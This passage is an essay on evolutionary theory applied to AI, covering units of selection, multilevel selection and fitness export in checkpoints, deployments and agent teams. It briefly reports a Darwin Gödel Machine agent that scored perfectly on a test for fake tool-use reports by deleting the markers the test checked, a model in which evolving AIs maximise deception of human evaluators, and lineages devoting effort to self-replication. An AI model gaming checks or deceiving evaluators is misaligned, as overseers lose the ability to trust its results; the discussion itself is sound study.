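Arthur doesn't claim that any of this is natural selection in the usual sense. Natural selection is the special case in which the changing entity is a population and its states persist through the reproduction of its members. So Arthur and Rainey can both be right. A chat assistant that improves with every update may be highly adapted without being a Darwinian individual, so evidence of adaptation alone doesn't establish that it is one.

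It's less clear that ordinary training fits Arthur's conditions. Arthur includes neural networks, whose weights *s* change at each step according to

*s* → *s* − *η*∇*L*,

where *L* measures the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. States with a low error do tend to persist, because the steps become smaller there. But the changes are not random in the way that the spins of the lock are. Training calculates which way to move, and chance enters mainly through the choice of examples at each step. A developer who tries out updates to a product and reverses the ones that users dislike comes closer to the lock. Arthur admits that the conditions may fit too many processes, which limits how much we learn from finding that one more process fits them.

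An update may replace the model behind a product, but retraining usually saves the new weights as a separate file, so the old checkpoint can survive. If the developer deletes the old file each time, every checkpoint has exactly one successor. The checkpoints still form a line of descent, but they don't differ in reproductive success, so selection cannot act on them. If the old checkpoint stays in use and developers train several models from it, it is a parent and may have more offspring than its rivals. Families of open-weight models work like this. An archived checkpoint falls in between, because developers may or may not train new models from it later. Rainey's description therefore suits the product better than the checkpoints behind it.

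### How fast does designed variation lead to adaptation?

Mathematical models make it possible to separate the effects of selection from those of design. In the standard biological model, the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next is

Var(*f*)/⟨*f*⟩ + the average effect of mutation,

where ⟨*f*⟩ is the mean fitness and Var(*f*) its variance. Without mutation the second part vanishes, and mean fitness can't fall, which is a version of Fisher's theorem. If AIs design their successors, however, a child may have little in common with its parent, and the second part can be large and either positive or negative.

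Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, represents this with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Design runs in one direction, so a lineage never returns to an earlier program. *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, and the fitness *f*ₘ is the amount of computing power that people give to *m*'s descendants. People thus control fitness but not what the programs design. If **y**(*t*) lists the amount of each program in generation *t*, and **F** is a matrix with the fitness values on its diagonal, then

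**y**(*t* + 1) = **QF** **y**(*t*).

For example, if a program with fitness 2 designs program A three times out of four and program B otherwise, one unit of it turns into 1.5 units of A and 0.5 of B.

Fitness need not rise in this model. When each program has a single successor, like a checkpoint whose developer always deletes the old version, the line can get worse forever, because there are no rivals to displace it. In a tree with many branches, a program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent,

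*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞,

where *Z*ₙ(*s*) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program *n* has after *s* generations. The exponent is the line's average growth factor per generation over the very long run. A mediocre program can win if it is good at designing successors that are themselves good designers.

Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and the population meets a condition called *η*-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Without locking, mean fitness can go up and down indefinitely, even if some of each program's offspring are at least as fit as their parent. Locking resembles keeping the old checkpoint beside the new one, but the old one must keep receiving computing power in proportion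 to its fitness, so storing it in an archive isn't enough.

The same model gives some support to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view that breeders can create dangerous traits. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, *f* = *f*_C + *f*_D, and that programs inherit the two independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, evolution pushes both to their maximum. This result depends on deception increasing fitness, so evaluators who caught and penalised it could change the outcome. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, but grants that AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests. The model leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of code from different lineages, so it is only a rough guide to open text models, some of which have several parents.

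Harris makes no general assumption that designed changes are improvements. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao begin by assuming that they always are, and in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* they calculate how much this speeds things up. Individuals in their model choose between two actions, and only those who choose the successful one have offspring. The first action succeeds with probability *p*, and the same action succeeds for everyone in a generation. A lineage whose members choose it with probability *f* grows fastest in the long run when *f* = *p*. (Lo and Zhao use the same framework in a separate model of interacting human and AI populations.) Any other behaviour costs the lineage some growth, which they call its growth regret:

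*R*ₚ(*f*) = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

The environment then changes, so *p* takes a new value. A few individuals already behave in a way that suits the new value, and the rest keep the old behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population can adapt. In the table, Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, *λ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation, and *G*ₙ is the expected gain from the best of *n* variants. For the last column, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 starts out adapted, *λ* is 0.1, and the agent tries one variant per generation, which closes at most half of the gap.

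| Mechanism | What happens to the poorly adapted lineage | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations until 1% of the regret remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour stays the same and the adapted lineage outgrows it | 2Δ | About 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns, and its offspring inherit what it learned | −2 log(1 − *λ*) | About 22 |
| Agent-directed | It tries *n* variants, keeps the best and then learns | −2 log(1 − *λ*) + 2*G*ₙ | About 6.2 |

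Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage is so rare at the start. The model has no mutation, so if no lineage started with the right behaviour, selection alone would never produce it. The ranking of the long-run rates holds only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *e*^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 in this example. With less effective learning, the Lamarckian population has a lower long-run rate than the Darwinian one, because learning makes the lineages more alike and so reduces the variation that selection acts on. Still, if *λ* were 0.05, learning alone would cut the regret to 1% in about 45 generations, long before Darwinian selection did.

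When AIs learn or search, selection continues, but its influence fades until the long-run rate of adaptation no longer depends on it. A population of models could meet Lewontin's conditions even if most of its adaptation came from design.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that learning and search move towards the right target. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. If it rewards a behaviour of 0.5 when 0.6 is best, the learning lineage settles at 0.5, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection can still correct the population if some individuals kept the right behaviour, but at about a quarter of the Darwinian rate in the table.

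Something similar has happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and the more successful versions become parents of later ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes how one descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up reports of tool use by removing the markers the test relied on to detect such reports.

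## Is a group's success counted in members or in new groups?

Checkpoints can be units of selection even though people copy them. Whether a group of models or instances can also be a unit of selection depends partly on how we measure the group's fitness. We can count the members it gains or the new groups it produces, and a group that gains many members may produce few new groups.

### Two kinds of multilevel selection

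The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished the two measures in 1988, and Okasha made the distinction central to *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the number of members it produces, while in MLS2 it is the number of new groups it produces, whatever their size.

Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, notes that Damuth and Heisler distinguished MLS1 from MLS2 by the traits under selection as well as by what one counts. MLS1 explains the spread of members' traits, such as a tendency to give alarm calls, while MLS2 explains the spread of group traits, such as the way groups divide up work. Later authors often reduce the distinction to what one counts.

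The two kinds of selection also require different kinds of heredity. Suppose caterpillars gather in clusters, and birds avoid clusters with many foul-tasting caterpillars. The survivors become moths, mate all over the forest, and leave young that gather in new clusters. Foul taste can spread by MLS1 as long as caterpillars resemble their parents. The clusters needn't resemble earlier clusters, and none of them has a parent cluster. MLS2 requires groups that descend from particular groups and resemble them. The viruses in a rabbit come closer to this, because a mosquito that carries some of them to another rabbit starts a new group with a definite parent group.

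This is why most authors hold that only MLS2 makes a collective a Darwinian individual in its own right. The clusters are interactors because they affect which caterpillars breed. But they have no offspring, so they can't form a Darwinian population. For the purposes of selection, they are part of each caterpillar's environment.

Okasha describes an evolutionary transition as a change from MLS1 to MLS2. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat 2023) illustrates the stages with the volvocine algae, which include both single-celled and many-celled species. At first, cells stay together because predators eat fewer of them in groups, and the two measures of group fitness are equal. Then the groups acquire a life cycle of their own, some cells begin to specialise in reproduction and others in keeping the group alive, and the measures are only proportional.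 Finally, once this division of labour is in place, the groups reproduce as groups, and Okasha holds that the two measures have become independent.

### Two deployments

Suppose two developers each run 100 instances of a model as a single deployment, meaning a group of instances working under one configuration. The configuration contains their instructions, tools and division of work. Deployment A grows to 300 instances without splitting. Deployment B's developer forks it, making separate copies of its configuration, and ends up with three deployments of 40 instances each.

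By MLS1, A is fitter, because it now has 3 instances for every one it started with and B has only 1.2. By MLS2, B is fitter, because there are three groups where there was one, while A is still one group. (If we counted only new groups, A would score 0 instead of 1, but B would still be ahead.)

The two measures are related by

members per original member = number of groups × relative size,

where relative size is the average size of the resulting groups divided by the size of the original. For A this gives 1 × 3 = 3, and for B it gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If new groups are always as large as their parents, the measures are equal. In one of Bourrat's examples, ten members have two offspring each, and the 20 offspring form two groups of ten, so the group's fitness is 2 either way. If new groups are smaller than their parents, but by the same proportion for every type of group, the measures still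 put the types in the same order. They can disagree about which type is fitter only if the types differ in relative size, as A and B do.

### Bourrat's objection

Bourrat points out in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* (2015) that a mouse is not fitter than an elephant just because it has more young per generation. An elephant's generation is much longer, and the two animals live in different environments. Bourrat argues that people make a similar mistake when they compare the fitness of members with the fitness of groups.

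Sexual reproduction is a well-known case. In a stable environment, asexual organisms outbreed sexual ones, which spend half their reproductive effort on males. Yet sexual species tend to last longer than asexual ones. Okasha took this to mean that selection among organisms favours asexuality while selection among species favours sex. But biologists usually measure an organism's success over one generation and a species' success over periods of up to millions of years, during which the environment changes. Bourrat expects that sexual organisms would also leave more descendants over the longer period. Selection would then be a single process that changes direction over time, rather than two opposing processes.

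Bourrat also imagines two types of many-celled organism. In the first, the number of cells doubles in each cell generation, and each organism has three offspring. In the second, more of the cells are sterile, so the number grows by a factor of only 1.43. But the sterile cells gather resources that let the organism grow for longer and have four offspring. The second type therefore seems to be the fitter organism even though its cells seem less fit. When Bourrat measures the cells' fitness over the organism's whole life, however, it is 3 for the first type and 4 for the second, the same as the fitness of the organisms.

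To establish that selection acts separately at two levels, Bourrat would compare two types at both levels, in the same environment and over the same period, and check whether the type that does better at one level does worse at the other. The two deployments seem to pass this test because we counted instances and groups on the same day, but B's new groups were less than half grown that day. The table continues the example, assuming that A can't grow beyond 300 instances.

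| Stage | Deployment A | Deployment B | Members per original member (A, B) | Groups per original group (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 in one group | 100 in one group | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B has forked | 300 in one group | 120 in three groups | 3, 1.2 | 1, 3 |
| B's forks have regrown | 300 in one group | 300 in three groups | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Each fork has forked and regrown | 300 in one group | 900 in nine groups | 3, 9 | 1, 9 |

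Once B's forks regrow to 100 each, both lines have 300 instances, so A's lead in members was temporary. B still has more groups, and how much that matters depends on whether A can split too. If A can split into three groups of 100, the two lines are equal by both measures. If it can't, and B's groups keep forking, B ends up with more members and more groups.

The general argument in *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) depends on limits on group size. The total number of members is the number of groups multiplied by their average size. If that average can't rise or fall indefinitely, the number of members and the number of groups must have the same long-run growth rate.

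Bourrat accepts that the two measures can give different results if groups have no size limit and being small doesn't harm them. Suppose one type of group always produces two groups with three times the parent's members in total, while another always produces three groups with twice the parent's members in total. The first type will always have more members but fewer groups than the second. But the second type's groups shrink by a third each generation, so a line that began with 100 members per group would average less than one member per group by the twelfth generation. Species may be a more realistic exception, since a species can have any number of members and one that rarely splits may still be very numerous. Bourrat thinks the measures might still agree for species if small ones die out more often.

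AI deployments may be another exception, at least for a while. An animal has a typical adult size, but a developer with enough computers can run a million instances under one configuration. Such a deployment could therefore keep growing long after a body or a bee colony would have had to reproduce.

### Replies to Bourrat

Okasha had already defended the distinction as factual in 2011, against the philosopher Kenneth Waters, who considered it a matter of convention. He also rejected the argument that selection among groups can't be independent because groups consist of their members. A group's success must depend on something about its members, he said, but not necessarily on their fitness. Elliott Sober agreed. Bourrat responds that one type of member can't take over a population in the long run while the groups it forms die out.

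This response works only if fitness means long-run growth. But Bourrat also argues that no single period is best for measuring fitness, because no single set of environmental conditions is the true one. If conditions change quickly, the long-run growth may never happen. For example, if B's developer retires the model while each fork still has 40 instances, the forks won't regrow and close the gap. Bourrat's later work partly allows for this by recommending a separate measure of fitness for each stage of a transition.

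The blog post *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2* replied directly. Its author was not convinced that the two measures must always agree and asked for a counterexample, which would be a gene that becomes more common among colonies but less common among cells over the same period. The author tried several candidates, but none worked. In one, a mutation makes half the cells in a four-celled colony sterile, so the colony has two four-celled daughters instead of four. This halves the colony's fitness whether it is counted in colonies or in cells.

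That attempt failed because the daughter colonies were full-sized. The two deployments meet the challenge if we stop counting just after the fork. By then, the share of groups with B's tendency to fork has risen from half to three quarters, while the share of instances with it has fallen from half to about 29%. Bourrat could fairly object that we stopped in the middle of a life cycle. So the example shows that the measures can disagree over the same period, but not that they will keep disagreeing.

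Bourrat criticised Okasha together with the biologist Richard Michod, who developed the theory that fitness passes from members to groups. But according to a referee's comment published with *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Michod himself accepts that the fitness of cells and groups can't be formally separated.

Bourrat wants biologists to keep using MLS2, since counting a group's offspring is often much easier than tracking all its members over many generations. He also grants that if MLS1 and MLS2 concern different traits, as Damuth and Heisler proposed, there might be a case for treating them as truly different. And he thinks the life cycles of members and groups do separate during a transition. The usual test of individuality can therefore survive his objection. Even if there is only one process of selection, we can still ask whether groups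 have parents and offspring of their own.

Bourrat's argument also assumes that a group consists entirely of its members. When it doesn't, he says, the two measures are no longer necessarily linked. A deployment includes a configuration and perhaps a store of shared notes, as well as its instances. If nobody uses it overnight, it can have no instances at all and still start work again in the morning. An animal could not lose all its cells and then recover, so Bourrat's strict conclusion may not apply to deployments.

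### What would an offspring deployment be?

A fork of a group's configuration is the simplest candidate for an offspring, but not every split produces one. A developer might spread a deployment over three data centres. If one configuration still governs all three and they receive every update together, they are parts of one larger group. They can count as offspring only if each can change, and succeed or fail, separately from the others.

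When a supplier installs a copy of an agent team for a new customer, it is less certain that an existing team has reproduced. If the supplier installs every team from a standard template, the teams are siblings and the template is their parent. An earlier customer's team would be the parent only if the supplier copied it along with the changes it had acquired. One test is whether a change to the earlier team would have changed the new one.

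A successor model family can be the offspring of an older one. But as with checkpoints, selection has nothing to act on if each family just replaces the last.

Parent and offspring groups must also share something that sets them apart from other groups. Weights would do this only in a population whose groups run different checkpoints, because all deployments of the same checkpoint have identical weights. Two teams might run the same weights, but instances check each other's work in one and work alone in the other. If the first team's forks keep this practice, and it affects how many further forks they leave, then selection is acting on a trait of the group.

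Offspring needn't contain any physical part of their parent. The philosopher James Griesemer requires such material overlap for reproduction, but Godfrey-Smith requires only that the parent's form be a cause of the offspring's. As Bourrat explains, Godfrey-Smith's main example is the retrovirus, whose offspring contain none of the parent's material. Griesemer replies that parent and offspring do overlap under some descriptions of the virus. Godfrey-Smith's view is easier to apply to software, since copying a configuration to another computer usually transfers none of the original hardware.

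### Instances or computing power?

MLS1 has its own practical problem when applied to AI, because developers can start and stop instances at will. A tax assistant might go from 100 instances to 300 just before a filing deadline and drop to 20 a week later. The rise would reflect demand rather than reproduction by the instances already running. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. That figure is better evidence of OpenAI's interest in the problem than of the agents' reproductive success.

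Growth in instances can still be a rough measure of fitness. For things that don't reproduce, Bourrat accepts a growth rate or survival time instead. But the growth has to result from differences between the deployments rather than their circumstances. A firm could test this by assigning users at random to two configurations during the same weeks and seeing which needed more instances as users returned.

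The counting period should also be long enough to include rare events. In Lo and Zhao's model, instances that devote everything to their own replication multiply fastest in normal times. But instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can stop many of them at once, and people may prefer to restore the helpful ones. Under some conditions, a lineage that devotes part of its effort to helping people therefore grows faster in the long run, though a count taken between failures would rank it lower.

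One could instead count the computing power a deployment uses. Suppose A's developer reached 300 instances by compressing the model, so that each instance needs a third of the computing power it did before. A's fitness is still 3 when measured in instances, but only 1 when measured in computing power, which is lower than B's 1.2 if B's instances need as much as before. The choice of unit can therefore reverse the ranking of A and B even within MLS1.

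Computing power is scarce, so it is closer than the number of instances to what deployments compete for, but measuring success by it can count waste as growth. The compressed version of A may serve three times as many people on the same machines and show no growth, while a deployment that takes ten times as many steps to do the same job would seem to have grown. Computing power is the better unit for studying competition over machines, and instances are better for studying how widely people use a configuration, provided that each instance does a similar amount of work. Both vary with demand, so they should be averaged over busy and quiet periods. Neither measures success in the MLS2 sense, which is the number of new groups a group founds.

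Counting new groups avoids some of these difficulties, but copying a configuration takes almost no effort, so a developer could make a thousand forks in a minute and never run them. Biologists often don't count offspring that die before they can breed, and a similar rule would help here. A fork would count once it had its own users or, more strictly, once somebody had forked it in turn.

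## Does fitness pass from the members to the group?

A deployment could found many forks even if each of its members would do just as well alone. By contrast, an animal's muscle cell soon dies if it leaves the body, although its distant ancestors lived alone. Richard Michod describes this change as an export of fitness. As a new individual forms, its members lose the ability to reproduce alone, and the group gains the ability to reproduce as a whole. The visible sign of export is fitness decoupling, in which the group's fitness rises while its members' falls.

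### Michod's model

Volvocine algae swim with whip-like flagella, and a cell can't divide while it has flagella. Swimming helps a cell survive, so survival and reproduction conflict. Michod (2006) builds a simple model of this conflict in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*.

Each cell has a viability *v*, its capacity to survive, and a fecundity *b*, its capacity to reproduce. A cell living alone needs both, so its fitness is

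*w* = *vb*.

In a group, the cells pool their contributions. The group's viability *V* is the average of its cells' viabilities, its fecundity *B* is the average of their fecundities, and its fitness is

*W* = *VB*.

The result depends on averaging before multiplying. Michod averages first because a colony swims with the combined force of all its flagella, and does so before any cell divides. If we multiplied first, a group could never be fitter than its average member.

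Suppose the trade-off curve between viability and fecundity bows inward, so that a generalist, which divides its effort equally, gets less than half of the maximum for each, here 0.4. A soma specialist only keeps the group alive, so it has a viability of 1 and a fecundity of 0. A germ specialist only reproduces, so it has a viability of 0 and a fecundity of 1. The table shows what happens as specialists replace generalists in a group of six cells.

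| Generalists | Soma specialists | Germ specialists | Average fitness of the cells if alone | Fitness of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.218 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, every cell would have a fitness of 0 alone, yet the group is fitter than it has ever been. The difference between the last two columns follows a formula,

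*W* = *w̄* − Cov(*v*, *b*),

where *w̄* is the average fitness of the cells and the covariance is negative when cells that are good at one thing are bad at the other. For the six specialists, the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the group's fitness is 0.25.

Whether specialising helps depends on the shape of the trade-off. If it were a straight line, generalists would have 0.5 of each capacity and their group would also score 0.25, so specialising would gain nothing. If it bowed outward and generalists had 0.6 of each, their group would score 0.36 and specialising would lower the score. Michod thinks that the trade-off bows outward in single-celled volvocine algae and increasingly inward as colonies get bigger, because reproduction becomes more burdensome. This would explain why only the larger species have fully specialised cells, even though the cells of small colonies are also clones.

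This has some experimental support. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* reports on ten genetically uniform lines of a single-celled alga that lived with a predator for a long time. Growth in groups was heritable, and the trade-off between reproduction and survival bowed inward. But *Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony* finds that some cells may specialise even under an outward-bowed trade-off if their positions in the colony matter and, for example, viability is much more important than fecundity.

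Michod also simulated the process with 10,000 cells in groups of six, using the trade-off *v* = *e*^(−4*b*). The cells began with a wide range of reproductive effort, and after 100 generations they had specialised completely. Cells that lived alone settled at a fecundity of 0.25 and a fitness of 0.092, about half the fitness of the groups of specialists.

In both the table and the simulation, the group's fitness stops being proportional to the average fitness of its cells, which Okasha takes to mark the passage from MLS1 to MLS2. But the simulated groups don't reproduce as groups. In each generation, the program draws cells from across the existing groups, favouring the fitter ones, and mixes them into new groups, so no group has a particular parent. Michod didn't intend this as a picture of real development, but it means that a division of labour can evolve in groups that, like the clusters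 of caterpillars, don't produce offspring groups. Specialised members are therefore not enough to show that MLS2 has begun.

### Mats of bacteria

Discussions of decoupling often cite an experiment that Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues published in 2014 on *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form mats. As *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes it, they kept lineages of mats going for multiple generations, taking each lineage through a soma-like phase and a germ-like phase. They then let mats from 14 evolved lineages and 15 ancestral ones compete against an ancestral strain for one mat generation, recorded how many persisted, and counted the cells in each mat. The evolved mats persisted more often but contained fewer cells, so group fitness seemed to have risen and cell fitness to have fallen. But the researchers measured the mats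 over a full generation and the cells over only part of a mat's development, because following the cells for longer was impractical.

### Is a member's fitness ever zero?

Bourrat objects that the cells of a complete organism do not have zero fitness, and that export theorists confuse a cell's own survival and reproduction with its contribution to the group's. Somatic cells divide many times as a body grows, so they have fertility even if they contribute nothing to the organism's fertility. Germ cells have to stay alive until they reproduce, so they have viability. If they had none, the organism would have no offspring.

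Bourrat needs another argument for somatic cells that never divide. If a colony needs a certain number of somatic cells to stay afloat, adding one where they are scarce leads to more cells in the next generation of colonies. Bourrat concludes that the somatic cell has reproduced in Godfrey-Smith's formal sense, which doesn't require it to pass on any material. The added cell doesn't increase the number of somatic cells in particular, but Bourrat replies that germ cells also produce both kinds.

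This makes reproduction very easy, and it's doubtful that a cell that merely keeps the colony afloat is the main cause of any new cell, as Godfrey-Smith's working definition requires. Bourrat's safer argument uses kin selection theory, in which an individual's fitness also includes the offspring it helps its relatives produce. The somatic and germ cells of a clone are genetically identical, so a somatic cell that never divides still has fitness in this wider sense.

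Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reply that it is the cells' counterfactual fitness that falls, meaning the fitness that cells with the same traits would have if they lived alone. They say nobody claimed that the cells' actual fitness falls to zero. The 2006 paper partly supports this reply, since it explains that specialised cells "by themselves would have a low fitness". But Michod also wrote there that the fitness of cells "within the group" declines to near zero, so Bourrat's reading was understandable.

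The reply redefines decoupling as a contrast between how well cells do inside a group and how well they would do alone, rather than between the success of cells and the success of groups. Shelton and Michod describe an alga whose cells die sooner if they grow faster, so a moderate growth rate is best for a cell on its own. Once cells form colonies, a large colony protects its members from dying, and a different growth rate becomes best. Cells that evolve the new rate would do worse alone. Because all the cells in a colony are alike, calculating fitness by cells or by colonies gives the same result.

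Shelton and Michod assume that, apart from chance effects and linked genes, only group-level selection can make cells worse at living alone. On this assumption, the decline in counterfactual fitness measures how far a transition has gone. Bourrat accepts that counterfactuals can be useful in explanations but denies that they describe a cell's real fitness. Similarly, a person who would have died in infancy without milk doesn't have zero fitness.

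### Traits instead of transfers

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues argue that the transfer of fitness is only a metaphor. Two of their co-authors, Hammerschmidt and Rainey, worked on the *Pseudomonas* experiment. The paper distinguishes three ways of measuring a cell's fitness.

| What one follows | What one ignores | What the measure is good for |
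|---|---|---|
| Cells inside one group | Births and deaths of groups | Predicting which line of cells, such as a cancer, will take over a body |
| Cells living alone | Growth and shrinkage of groups | Inferring what the single-celled ancestor was like |
| All cells over the groups' whole life cycle | Nothing | Comparing the fitness of cells with the fitness of groups |

Once the mix of group sizes is stable, only the last measure has to match the groups' fitness. The cell counts from the *Pseudomonas* mats belong in the first row, and counterfactual fitness belongs in the second. Either measure can fall while the groups do better. But Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues deny that anything moves from cells to groups when this happens, because the cells' actual fitness remains equal to the groups' and the fitness of cells that don't exist can't be transferred.

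They also deny that a fall in counterfactual fitness drives the transition. Yeast cells that live alone do best when they are round, but in the clusters known as snowflake yeast, long cells do better because more of them fit together. If long cells were also better for solitary yeast, the clusters would still evolve long cells, even though counterfactual fitness would rise instead of falling. How well the cells would do alone therefore doesn't affect how they evolve in a cluster.

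Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues prefer to track traits and the trade-offs between them. In their account, groups form first. Common mutations then improve the groups' survival at the expense of cell growth, and counterfactual fitness tends to fall during this phase. Later, rare mutations improve both traits, which breaks the trade-off that constrained the ancestral cells. In their simulation, the groups' fitness rises throughout but counterfactual fitness falls only in the earlier phase, so a researcher who looked only for decoupling would miss the later changes.

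Some cyanobacteria have broken a trade-off between photosynthesis and capturing nitrogen from the air. Photosynthesis produces oxygen, which interferes with the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen. Some single-celled species photosynthesise during the day and capture nitrogen at night. *Anabaena*, which grows in filaments, does both at once because some of its cells only capture nitrogen, which they exchange for the carbon products of their neighbours. Two of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lineages also seem to have broken their trade-off. They acquired a genetic switch that moved them quickly and reliably between the phases of their life cycle, and their mats persisted better without losing cells.

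Most of this criticism doesn't affect the mathematics of the older model. *Life History Trade-offs* (2022) presents it as a model of how a trade-off selects for a reproductive division of labour, and that description doesn't depend on a transfer of fitness.

The journal's editor and referees, whose comments appeared with *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, wanted to keep both approaches. They noted that organisms often break trade-offs without becoming part of a new individual, and the final paper likewise treats a broken trade-off as a marker only where groups have already formed and lasted. The editor also argued that the long cells of snowflake yeast are an adaptation to life in groups even though they break no trade-off. Measuring counterfactual fitness would detect this adaptation, so neither sign is necessary for a transition, and neither is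 sufficient without knowledge of the traits involved.

This compromise seems right, but counterfactual fitness can also fall for other reasons, so it needs careful interpretation. If neighbours help one another, any of them will do worse alone, wherever we draw the boundaries between groups. The environment can also impose groups on cells that have no adaptations for forming them. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues discuss a 2020 model by Black, Bourrat and Rainey in which microbes live on separate patches with limited food. The microbes evolve to grow more slowly, and the patches do better because they have more microbes left when it is time to colonise new patches. But the groups would disappear without the boundaries between patches.

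### Withdrawing an AI model's team

AI agents often work in teams in which one instance starts others, called subagents, and gives each of them part of a task. To apply the idea of counterfactual fitness, a developer could withdraw a member's team and see whether people still copy that member. The member has to be something that people copy, such as the subagent's checkpoint or the instructions that define its role, because a subagent instance has no offspring with or without a team.

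A team can have specialised members without any export of fitness from the weights they run on. Suppose one checkpoint fills every role in a programming team, with one instance instructed to write code and another to look for mistakes. The team can gain from this division of labour, as the algae do. But the checkpoint has lost nothing, because the developer can give it different instructions tomorrow. If the team disappeared, people would go on copying the checkpoint, though the instructions for finding a particular teammate's mistakes might be worthless.

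The result also depends on which teams the developer withdraws. A model that only translates might have little value alone but be useful in hundreds of different teams, so its reproduction isn't tied to the success of any single team. A developer should therefore test it once without its own team and once without any team. If people stop copying it only in the second test, it needs a team but not a particular one, which makes it more like a tradesman with many possible employers than a cell in a body.

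Even if nobody would copy a model without its team, selection may not have exported its fitness to the group. Poor performance alone is evidence of selection among groups only if, as Shelton and Michod assume, little else makes members worse alone. But developers can directly build a model that does poorly alone. For example, a firm might build a small model from scratch to sort documents for one larger model. Nobody would ever have copied the small model on its own, so it had no capacity for independent reproduction to lose.

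A firm might instead fine-tune a popular general assistant into a narrow specialist for a team. The model loses some general skills, either because the firm wanted a specialist or because fine-tuning weakened skills that the new examples didn't exercise. But if the firm made only one such team, and it didn't compete with other teams, selection among teams didn't contribute to the loss.

Exporting fitness through selection would require a longer history. A developer could start with 50 teams of general models, make small random changes to their members, and repeatedly copy the whole teams that attract the most users, without trying to make the members depend on one another. After 20 rounds, the members of the successful teams might communicate in terse notes that are useless outside the team, and people who once ran these models individually might no longer want them.

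To find out whether selection caused this, the developer could run a second set of teams from the same ancestors, with the same kinds of changes, but choose at random which teams to copy. If the models in both sets became equally useless alone, the changes themselves would explain the loss. If those in the first set lost much more, selection among teams would be the better explanation. For both sets, the developer should compare how many new checkpoints people derive from a model and from its ancestor when they can use each only alone, under the same conditions.

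Such a loss might be easier to reverse than in biology. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues discuss a model by Libby and colleagues in which cells accumulate mutations that help them in a group but harm them alone, so returning to solitary life becomes harder. A developer who has kept the ancestral checkpoint can deploy it again. The developer could then do without the specialised models, even though those models would still depend on their teams.

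### What would a broken trade-off look like?

The trait-based approach requires two traits that are hard to improve together in a model working alone. For a programming model, these might be how many tasks it finishes and how few mistakes it makes. Suppose that, on a fixed computing budget, a solitary model can finish 100 tasks a day with ten mistakes, or check its work more carefully and finish 60 with four. A team on the same total budget that finishes 110 tasks with three mistakes has done something the solitary model can't, whereas a team that finishes 60 with four has only made a trade-off that the solitary model could also make.

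Keeping the budget fixed is important because several instances usually use more computing power than one. The team and the solitary model should also come from the same base model. A newer base model may be both faster and more accurate than an older one, and so avoid that trade-off without a team.

The improvement would be relevant to a transition if it came from a trait that works only in a group and that new teams inherit from earlier ones. One such trait could be a shared notation for handing over half-finished work, which would be useless to a model working alone. To check whether the notation caused the improvement, the developer could remove it from some teams, leave their models and budget unchanged, and see whether the old trade-off returns. If the notation arose in one team and spread because that team's forks left more forks of their own, selection among teams would explain its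 spread. If the developer had instead written the notation and installed it in every team at once, the trade-off would be just as broken, but selection would have had no differences between teams to act on.

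## What mechanisms make a group able to be selected as one unit?

Selection among teams can spread a useful notation only if the teams differ from one another and stay separate long enough. It also works better if members can't spread in ways that harm their team. Living things have many mechanisms with these effects, and the philosopher Ellen Clarke uses them to define biological individuals in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013).

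### Policing and demarcation

Clarke begins with the problem of how to count aphids. Female aphids produce daughters without sex all summer and reproduce sexually once, at the end of the season. A whole summer's clone is one individual if an organism is everything that grows from one fertilised egg, but each insect is an individual if the egg need not be fertilised. The choice of definition affects biologists' predictions. Suppose every insect in a clone has gene variant A1 at the start of the summer, but selection raises a mutant variant, A2, to 80% by the end. Biologists who count only clones will expect next year's clones to have mostly A1, because they overlook selection within the clone.

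Biologists have proposed at least fifteen definitions of an organism. Clarke thinks most of them can be reconciled, because the features they are based on, such as sex or a single-celled stage, are different ways of performing one of two functions.

A policing mechanism is anything that inhibits selection among the parts of an object. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, for example, but other workers eat the eggs, so a worker can't easily compete with her sisters by raising her own young.

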